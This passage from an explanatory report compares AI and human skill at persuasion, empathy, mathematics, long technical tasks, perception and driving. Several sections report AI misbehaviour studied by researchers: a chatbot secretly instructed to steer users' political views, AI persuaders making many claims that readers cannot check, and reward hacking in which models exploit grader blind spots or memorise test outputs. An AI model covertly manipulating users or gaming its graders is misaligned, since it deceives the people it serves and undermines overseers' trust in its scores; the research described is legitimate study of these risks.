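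Persuasion takes more than fast typing. An AI restricted to slow, brief replies changed minds about as well as elite debaters who had trained against it. To match them in typed arguments with strangers, the AI must have been about as good overall at the other skills the task requires, such as picking points that suit the person and answering objections. If people had a social skill that machines lacked, the debaters should have done better than the AI once the researchers took away its speed.

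The AI may still have made up for weakness in one part of the skill with strength in another. An automated fact-checking system counted about 12 checkable claims per conversation from the slowed-down AI. The coached debaters made about 4.6, judging by the size of their improvement. The AI made more than twice as many claims in messages of similar length but was only as persuasive as the debaters, who may have persuaded more with each claim. When the researchers compared people and machines at equal numbers of claims, people were 1.4 points ahead across the full sample, though that gap was not quite statistically significant.

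The experiment also can't separate the effects of speed and length, because the researchers restricted both at once. They slowed the machine down but didn't try to speed the people up. The human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text. A debater with a file of prepared answers might have closed some of the gap.

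### More claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it made more factual claims. At full speed it made about 37 per conversation, three times as many as when they slowed it down. Slowing it down also lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, but lowered ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

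Thirteen groups is a small sample, and persuaders who make more claims may also differ in other ways. The explanation is still plausible, and it makes the skill look less admirable. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants could hardly tell them apart, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

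Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply when someone receives 37 claims in 15 minutes and has no practical way to check them.

Most of the effect also wore off. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI kept a small lead of 1.5 points, so its speed did not make its effect fade any faster than a person's.

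These experiments all used typed text between strangers. Canvassers usually talk to people, and in a courtroom or a negotiation a persuader's standing and manner may matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues weaken this objection by citing findings that political messages persuade only slightly better on video than in text, and that adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. The lack of existing relationships is a bigger gap in the evidence. Nobody in these experiments was trying to persuade a friend or a patient, and someone who has earned a person's trust over ten years may not need many claims to persuade them.

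### Donations and self-interest

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change a number on a scale without giving anything up. Participants had a bonus of £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

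Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. The AI got more people to donate, and those who donated gave more. Participants also rated it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

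This is better evidence than opinion ratings, but it doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition, because someone who gives 21p to help children may be doing what she wants. Their prediction remains untested, because a proper test would require persuading people to do something that harmed them, such as handing over their savings, and no ethics committee would allow that.

Their reasons for making it, that speed seldom matters and that people are already near the limit, now look weaker. In these conversations, speed, or the volume of text that came with it, made a difference of about four points, and the best people in the world at winning arguments fell well short of what a machine could do. Almost nobody may still be able to argue a stranger into harming himself, in which case machines and people would both fail.

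### Eight weeks of hints

A persuader that relies on volume should lose most of its advantage when it has to be discreet. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe a relevant experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, although they designed it to test whether an AI company could secretly steer its users.

The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they divided the users at random. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other users' chatbot had no such instructions. At the end, some of these other users had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly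 argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first of these could be chance. (These points count people changing sides, so they aren't comparable with the points on Hackenburg's scale.)

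One reason is that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues chose it because it touches on jobs, money and AI, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention, and the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations.

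Rarity doesn't explain everything, however. The secret instructions raised the share of users who saw at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions could have changed only those users' minds, the effect on them was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hints were also short. Sentences that mentioned basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation, roughly one message from Hackenburg's slowed-down AI, while the open chatbot wrote 212. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw over twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

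Even with this restrained approach, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but more users would notice.

The results fit the view that AI persuades by volume, since an AI has little effect when it can say only a little. But no human persuader took part, so the results don't show that a person would be better at persuading through hints. Velez and colleagues note that the covert effect was about as large as the effect of campaign advertisements on how voters see a candidate. Professional human persuaders, then, don't usually achieve much either when the audience hasn't agreed to a long conversation.

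*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had access to a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also doubts that AI is ahead of professionals outside the lab, and points out that persuasion covers far more than winning an argument. It also includes building a relationship, holding a crowd's attention and deceiving someone. The laboratory results cover only the persuasion of people who have already agreed to sit and read.

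### Reading and answering emotions

Comforting someone seems even less likely to improve with speed. Researchers have studied it in three ways that people easily confuse. They give machines tests of emotional understanding, ask readers to rate machines' replies, and ask whether people would rather hear from a machine or a person.

Language models have scored higher than people on tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models answered an average of 81% of questions correctly on five standard tests. People had averaged 56% when psychologists first validated the tests. The two groups didn't sit the tests together, and the models may have seen published questions in training. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*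 summarises an earlier comparison of GPT-4 with 1,907 people, which had more mixed results. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding irony, hints and false beliefs, but worse at recognising faux pas.

In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-4o beat people, including those with formal training in psychology, on a test of emotional understanding, but people were better at recognising fear. Language models also scored well below people on a questionnaire about feeling what others feel. The questionnaire is weak evidence about skill because it asks respondents to describe themselves. A model that reports few feelings may be describing itself accurately, and it could still respond well to someone who is grieving.

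Machines also do well when people rate actual replies. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to compare replies to accounts of personal experiences. The raters found the AI's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and preferred them even when they knew which replies the AI had written. But the raters were onlookers, and a person in distress may not find the same replies comforting.

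*Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, comes closer to measuring comfort. Participants felt more heard after an AI's response (average rating 5.43) than after one from a human expert (4.15) or non-expert (4.39). They also felt better able to cope (5.45, compared with 3.83 and 3.96). The experts did no better than the non-experts, which suggests their training didn't teach them to write a short message that helps a stranger. Their real skill may lie in what they do over several meetings, which these ratings don't measure.

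One possible weakness of AI's replies is their sameness. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes them as following a template. Someone who reads only one reply can't notice the template and may find it very comforting, but after twenty replies it might start to sound generic. A friend has an advantage here because she can remember what she said last time and what came of it, although a chatbot with a record of past conversations could do some of this.

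When people care who is speaking, the machine's lead shrinks or disappears. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that most people feel less heard and supported once they learn that a comforting message came from AI. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) found that people choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher. Onlookers can judge a message purely as writing, but its recipient may also want to know that somebody cared enough to write it.

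This preference gives people an advantage, but not in cognitive skill. A clumsy note from a friend can mean more than a perfect one from a machine because the friend chose to spend some of her limited time writing it. More data or faster computers would not let a machine offer the same thing, though it could get the benefit dishonestly by letting the reader believe a person wrote the note.

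## Whether machines succeed only where answers can be checked

Forecasters and persuaders have no scoring rule while they work, yet machines have matched the best teams at forecasting and surpassed champion debaters at typed persuasion. Still, machines have had their clearest successes in games, programming and parts of mathematics, where a program can often check the answer. Some AI researchers therefore revise the claim, arguing that the scoring rule matters much more than the amount of data or the number of options.

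The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. Other tasks are the opposite. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

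1. Everyone agrees what a good answer is.
2. A check takes seconds.
3. A machine can check many answers at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks quality.
5. The check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, has all five. A program can measure the outer hexagon and test whether any of the inner ones overlap or stick out. Google's AlphaEvolve has tackled this and similar problems with what Wei considers a very clever form of guess-and-check.

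Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, reached much the same view later that year. In *Verifiability*, he argues that the best predictor of whether computers would take a job in the 1980s was whether anyone could specify the work as rules, and that the best predictor now is whether a machine can practise the work. To practise, the machine must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for the good ones. If it can't, it must learn the skill by imitating people, or from training on other tasks that happens to carry over.

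Neither essay supports the claim that machines succeed only where answers can be checked. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check, which doesn't rule out success on other tasks, and Karpathy names two other ways for a machine to acquire a skill. The set of tasks that the revised claim covers also isn't fixed, because people can make a task checkable by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for code.

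### What a checker is worth

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts. With a perfect checker, it can make 500 attempts and keep one that passes. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, which is over 99%. Without any way to tell good attempts from bad ones, the model has to pick one at random, and its chance of success stays at 1%.

A checker that makes mistakes is much less useful. Suppose it passes every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct, the checker passes those 100 along with 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the answers that pass are correct. On a problem ten times harder, where one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the figure falls to 2%. Harder problems therefore need more reliable checkers. Proof checkers are so useful because they almost never pass a wrong proof.

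Training benefits similarly, since it reinforces the attempts that score above average, as with the replies to customers' complaints. If every attempt fails, none is above average, and the model learns nothing. When the scores come from a reliable checker, developers can repeat this on a huge scale without reinforcing the checker's mistakes. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that models trained this way spontaneously learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches.

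In an essay on verifiability, Kim distinguishes two situations that are easily confused. In one, a program can check the answer to the problem being solved, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests. In the other, developers train a model on related problems whose answers they have, such as old competition questions, and the model may then face a new problem for which nobody has an answer key. If machines can succeed in the second situation, their success is not limited to problems whose answers can be checked, though it might still depend on training with checkable answers.

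### Search and ideas in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so about one in eleven produced a result. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says most of the problems got only one prompt. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker.

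OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. A proof checker would have rejected that step. OpenAI had warned that results without a computer-checkable version might contain errors, as Chen (2026) notes in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

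OpenAI's model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture that October. This proof has drawn the clearest testimony about whether the model found its results by going through many options or by having new ideas. The conjecture is about how well a computer can approximate answers to problems that are too hard to solve exactly. Suppose a town wants to post as few guards as possible at street corners, with a guard on at least one end of every street. A simple method is to pick any unguarded street, put guards at both ends, and repeat. Every solution needs a guard on at least one of those two corners, so this method never uses more than twice the minimum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even 1.99 times the minimum is NP-hard.

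The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. In his 2026 blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson reports her judgement that the proof uses a completely new construction, so a list of known techniques would not have contained it.

An earlier success also seems to have required more than search. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but a diamond made of two unit equilateral triangles gives five. A computer could search for arrangements of 10 or 20 points that give many such pairs. But the conjecture was about how the number of pairs grows as n increases without limit, so no finite list of arrangements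 could have refuted it.

The minimum spanning tree problem asks for the cheapest way to connect a network, such as a set of villages that need electricity. A textbook method sorts the possible links by cost and adds each one in turn, cheapest first, unless it would close a loop. Sorting m links takes about m × log₂ m steps, or 20 million for a million links. Since the 1990s, computer scientists had known a method whose time grows in proportion to m, but it relied on random choices. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that is just as fast and makes no random choices.

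Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra), and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Aaronson quotes them in another post that month and says such use of AI has become standard. Timing the program on a million networks would not have shown that it is fast on all of them, so someone had to prove it.

The mathematician Terence Tao had expected nearly the opposite division of labour. In June, according to a magazine profile that Willison (2026) quotes, he foresaw large collaborations with "humans claiming the creative parts" and AI doing most of the technical work.

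The search for elliptic curves of high rank fits Tao's description better. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians want to know which points on it have coordinates that are whole numbers or fractions. One is x = 3, y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that just touches the curve there meets it again at another such point, x = 1.29, y = 0.383, and further steps like this produce infinitely many more. Every such point on this curve can be produced from a single starting point, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

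*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. They have a nearly ideal scoring rule, since a computer can confirm that 32 points lie on a curve and are independent, and 32 is better than 31. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and another record curve would not answer that.

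So AI's contribution looked most like search on the problem with the best scoring rule. For the Unique Games Conjecture and the spanning tree problem, a proof is either right or wrong, and a proof checker doesn't score partial progress. Both problems therefore lacked Wei's fifth property, but AI still supplied the ideas.

The model probably tried many approaches, perhaps hundreds, before it found one that worked. Mathematicians also try many, and the small amount of computation the model used shows that it chose them well. OpenAI put the computation for each October result at about three hours of use of ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot, Chen reports. In August an earlier model had solved ten open problems with tokens worth roughly $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Blind search through possible proofs is hopeless, so a machine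 that finds one in an afternoon must be good at telling which ideas are promising, and this is what people usually mean by mathematical insight.

Many of these proofs also belong to Kim's second situation. In August the model found the arguments before it wrote computer-checkable versions of them, and more than half of the October manuscripts had no such version. In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such answers are hard to verify without expert review. Models presumably acquired much of their skill by practising on problems with known answers, but then used it where no program was available to check the result.

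A problem can be hard even when its answer can be checked. The October model produced nothing worth publishing on about nine out of ten problems, though proofs of those would have been just as checkable as the ones it found. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

### How far machines get on long technical tasks

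METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared checkable and uncheckable work more directly. It measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. To calculate this, METR finds out how long skilled people take on each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has the model try the same tasks.

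The method fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people t hours and the model's horizon is h, the estimated chance of success is roughly

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1 and a horizon of 27 hours, the model would succeed at 75% of 9-hour tasks, 50% of 27-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't describe how long the model itself takes, which may be a few minutes.

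Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Antipov (2026), in a detailed Russian-language account, *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом*, reports that METR often could not find experts who could beat the best models at programming and optimisation.

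The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. METR added 36 harder tasks to its older set, and for 31 of them specialists only estimated how long people would need. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's method and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for machines as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

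A bigger problem is that the tasks are tidier than real work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give about nine hours and six hours for the same models, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

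The direction of this gap fits the revised claim, though the difficulty of checking answers may not explain all of it, since models also lack much of a company's tacit knowledge. The research group Epoch AI also found that progress has sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which fits the claim too. It warns that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have seen the same acceleration.

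### Judgement without an answer key

METR's update also included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR could use in its research. METR's staff graded the designs and judged none good enough to use. Antipov writes that the models kept proposing familiar tests with automatically checkable results, even when instructed to do something else. Their training relied heavily on automatically checkable tasks, which may explain this.

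In another task, models scored the quality of criticisms of philosophical arguments. The best models' scores agreed with expert opinion more closely than METR estimates an expert's would after five minutes' thought, but no public model matched METR's estimate for experts given 15 minutes.

Choosing what to study may be the hardest research skill to check, because it can take years to find out that a choice was bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this skill, the ability to tell better research proposals from worse ones. A Claude model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals and includes only judgements that researchers felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the test's answers 77%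 of the time. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's best models in August 2026, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way. The model probably did worse than the researchers and may have done only slightly better than chance. The proposals also came from a single young field, and a machine wrote all of them, so the test doesn't cover thinking of a good question.

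Because tests like these use human opinion as the answer key, they can show that a machine is worse than people but can hardly show that it is better. If researchers' joint verdict is right about 90 pairs out of 100, a machine that judged every pair correctly would score only 90%, losing marks on the ten pairs where it was right and the researchers were wrong. This may explain part of the apparent human lead on work that can't be checked, but it cannot explain all of it, since the models scored below the human standard.

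Prose has no correct answer to check against either, but readers can compare two passages without knowing who wrote them. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) made this comparison in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Writers with graduate training in fiction and three AI models each produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked from a prompt alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages for both likeness to the author's style and writing quality. After the researchers trained one model further on each author's complete works, expert readers preferred its passages on both counts, by a wide margin for style and a smaller one for quality.

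In that further training, the model improved by imitating a body of text small enough to fit on one shelf, with no scoring rule. This counts against the revised claim, because the machine did better than trained people at something no program can grade. The result is limited, though. The human writers were imitating someone else's style, which is not what they trained for, and 450 words leave no room for a plot. The model also depended on an author who had already written the books.

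### Training a model to please a grader

When work can't be checked, developers can use a grader instead, as they did with the replies to complaints. The grader can be a person, a model trained on people's choices, or a language model with a written marking scheme. To train a model to write grant proposals, for example, developers might ask experts to list a dozen features of a good proposal, such as a statement of what result would prove its idea wrong. A grading model looks for each feature and adds up the marks, and training reinforces the proposals with the highest totals.

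Every grader makes mistakes, and picking the highest-scoring answers favors those the grader overrated. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If the best-scoring answer is 4 points above average, we should expect its true quality to be only 2 points above average, with error accounting for the other 2. This is disappointing but not harmful, since the answer is still better than most.

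Systematic mistakes do more damage. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that the grader overrates, such as a confident tone or an impressive but irrelevant reference. The trick has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten attempts, but is almost certain to appear in 10,000. Training then reinforces it, and it spreads to most of the model's answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. It also happens on checkable tasks, where a program can pass a weak set of tests by memorising the expected outputs. Developers can respond by adding more tests, but nobody knows how to write a complete set of tests for whether an idea is good.

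In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) studied how well models learn what a particular judge likes. An AI judge scores samples of a model's work by hidden criteria, and the model has to work out from a limited number of scores how to produce work the judge will rate highly. Leading models did better when they could see more scores. Claude Fable 5 learned the most from a small number but gained nothing from the largest number. This ability would let a model learn a good critic's taste from a few verdicts, but it would also let the model find a bad critic's weak spots, and no one could tell from the scores alone which had happened.

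Developers can limit reward hacking by stopping training early, penalising a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, or collecting fresh human judgements. But human experts are slow and expensive, so developers would like strong models to do the grading. METR's results suggest that such a grader becomes unreliable when the model it is training catches up with it. When a model graded tests designed by a weaker model, its scores agreed fairly well with those of METR's researchers, but it scored tests designed by equal or stronger models too highly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored some of GPT-6 Astra's designs 0.2 points higher on average than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

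### A boundary or a difference in speed

Machines have improved even at tasks whose results are hard to check, so checkability is not a fixed limit on what they can do. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year ago every model METR tried was "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". Models have also outperformed philosophers given five minutes, trained writers in an imitation contest, and elite debaters. Karpathy seems to have come to agree that checkability is not a fixed limit. In a 2026 interview, summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he suggests that everything will eventually be automatable and that checkability mainly determines the order in which tasks are automated.

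It is much less clear how fast machines are improving on work that can't be checked. METR has only a few judgement tasks, and the best result on one of them is still a design nobody wants to use. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (quoted in Faisal). Kapoor, whose prediction about forecasting has held so far, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

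The case that machines need checkable answers is stronger for far surpassing people than for matching them. Imitation alone tends to bring a machine to roughly the level of the people it imitates. AlphaZero went far beyond human level in chess because the rules settled who won each game, however strange its moves looked to a grandmaster. Human graders can help a machine do somewhat better than the people it imitates, since most people can recognise a better argument or sentence than they could produce. But once a machine's ideas are so good that graders can't tell them from nonsense, their judgements can't guide further training. Nobody has yet shown a machine outperforming people by as wide a margin as in chess on work that people can grade only by opinion, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the margin would also have to be judged by opinion.

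Much of this work does have a real test, but it is slow and costly. A funding agency could pick half its projects by machine and half by committee, then check ten years later which half had led to more discoveries. That would give it a way to score choices of research questions, but with only one set of results per decade, whereas a proof checker returns a result in seconds for almost nothing. Developers could shorten the wait by starting with old proposals whose outcomes are already known, just as forecasting systems can be trained on past elections, though the model's training data may already include those outcomes. On present evidence, checkability affects how fast and how cheaply machines learn a skill more than whether they can learn it at all, though the delay could be long for skills whose only real test takes a decade.

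## Whether perception and movement resist automation

Machines learned to prove conjectures before they learned housework, even though anyone can check whether a robot has hung a mug on its hook. This suggests that machines need more than a quick and reliable check to learn a skill.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who made this observation in 1988, explained it by evolution. Our ancestors' brains had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so these skills feel effortless to us. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and in Moravec's view it seems especially difficult only because we are still bad at it.

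Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, also estimated how much computation seeing takes. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million parts of an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each of these 10 million detections, so matching one retina takes a computer that runs over a billion instructions a second. For decades, the computers in robotics labs ran about a million instructions a second. Computers have the advantage in arithmetic, though, as Newman's multiplication example showed. A person's tens of billions of neurons process only about one digit a second.

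The paradox combines an observation about which tasks machines mastered first with an explanation of that order, and Narayanan disputes both in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has taken a sample of tasks and measured how hard each one is for people and for machines. AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright a picture is, and tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes difficulty for people and difficulty for machines look like opposites.

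This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a general law, but it is less effective against the historical observation. Researchers found chess and vision equally interesting and worked on both for decades, yet a chess program beat the world champion about 15 years before programs could reliably name the objects in a photograph.

### Does the age of a skill matter?

Moravec's evolutionary explanation has serious problems and has held up less well than his point about computing power. Animals have recognised objects for hundreds of millions of years, so by his account object recognition should have been among the last skills to be automated. But around 2012, neural networks learned to sort the labelled photographs in ImageNet, using graphics chips that were finally fast enough. Narayanan notes that most of the scientific ideas behind those networks predate Moravec's book. Speech recognition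 improved in much the same way, with recordings and transcripts as the data, although speech evolved far more recently than sight.

Movement also doesn't fit the expectation that older skills are harder to automate. Walking is much older than using a screwdriver, but several companies have built robots that walk, and nobody has built one that uses its hands as well as a person.

Some visual skills have been slower to automate. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models that handle both pictures and text with six- and seven-year-olds. The models did far worse than the children on elementary visual tasks, and larger models were not reliably better. *BabyVision* (2026) found similar failures on puzzles such as following a line across a picture or choosing the piece that fits a gap. It suggests that the models convert shapes into something like words and lose the exact curve of an edge. In *The Unwritten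 Benchmark* (2026), a test of abstract perception, people were right about 81% of the time on silent video, while most of the models tested scored below 10%.

The two tests involving children's tasks date from January 2026, so they may understate what current models can do. But the failures are consistent with missing detail in the training data. A web caption may mention the cup in a picture, but it will hardly ever describe the exact outline of the handle.

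### Driverless cars against human drivers

Driving combines perception with movement, and Gigerenzer uses it as an example of an uncertain world. In Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, he predicts that we will not have Level 5 cars, which could drive safely in all conditions without human backup, because human drivers are unpredictable and AI has trouble with uncertainty. He expects Level 4 cars instead, which drive themselves only within restricted areas.

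Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Over that distance, they were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, regardless of fault, which is 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had. They were in roughly 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers.

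The human benchmark comes from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The table gives the main crash types.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
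|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' incident descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. This excluded trivial events that companies had to report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often but were rear-ended only 40% less often. So in many of the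 rear-end crashes in Waymo's own data, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo.

The study by Teoh and his colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% lower rate in San Francisco, but for injury crashes only and over a longer period. The choice of benchmark probably also contributes to the difference, since Waymo adjusts for the districts where its cars drive, while the IIHS study used the whole urban area.

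A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmarks. Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

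These comparisons have limits. They cover city streets in places with little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. The cars can also get help from remote workers in unusual situations. Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths, and the human average they beat includes drunk and drowsy drivers. The results also can't be extended to other companies, because such studies need mileage figures that only some operators publish, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out.

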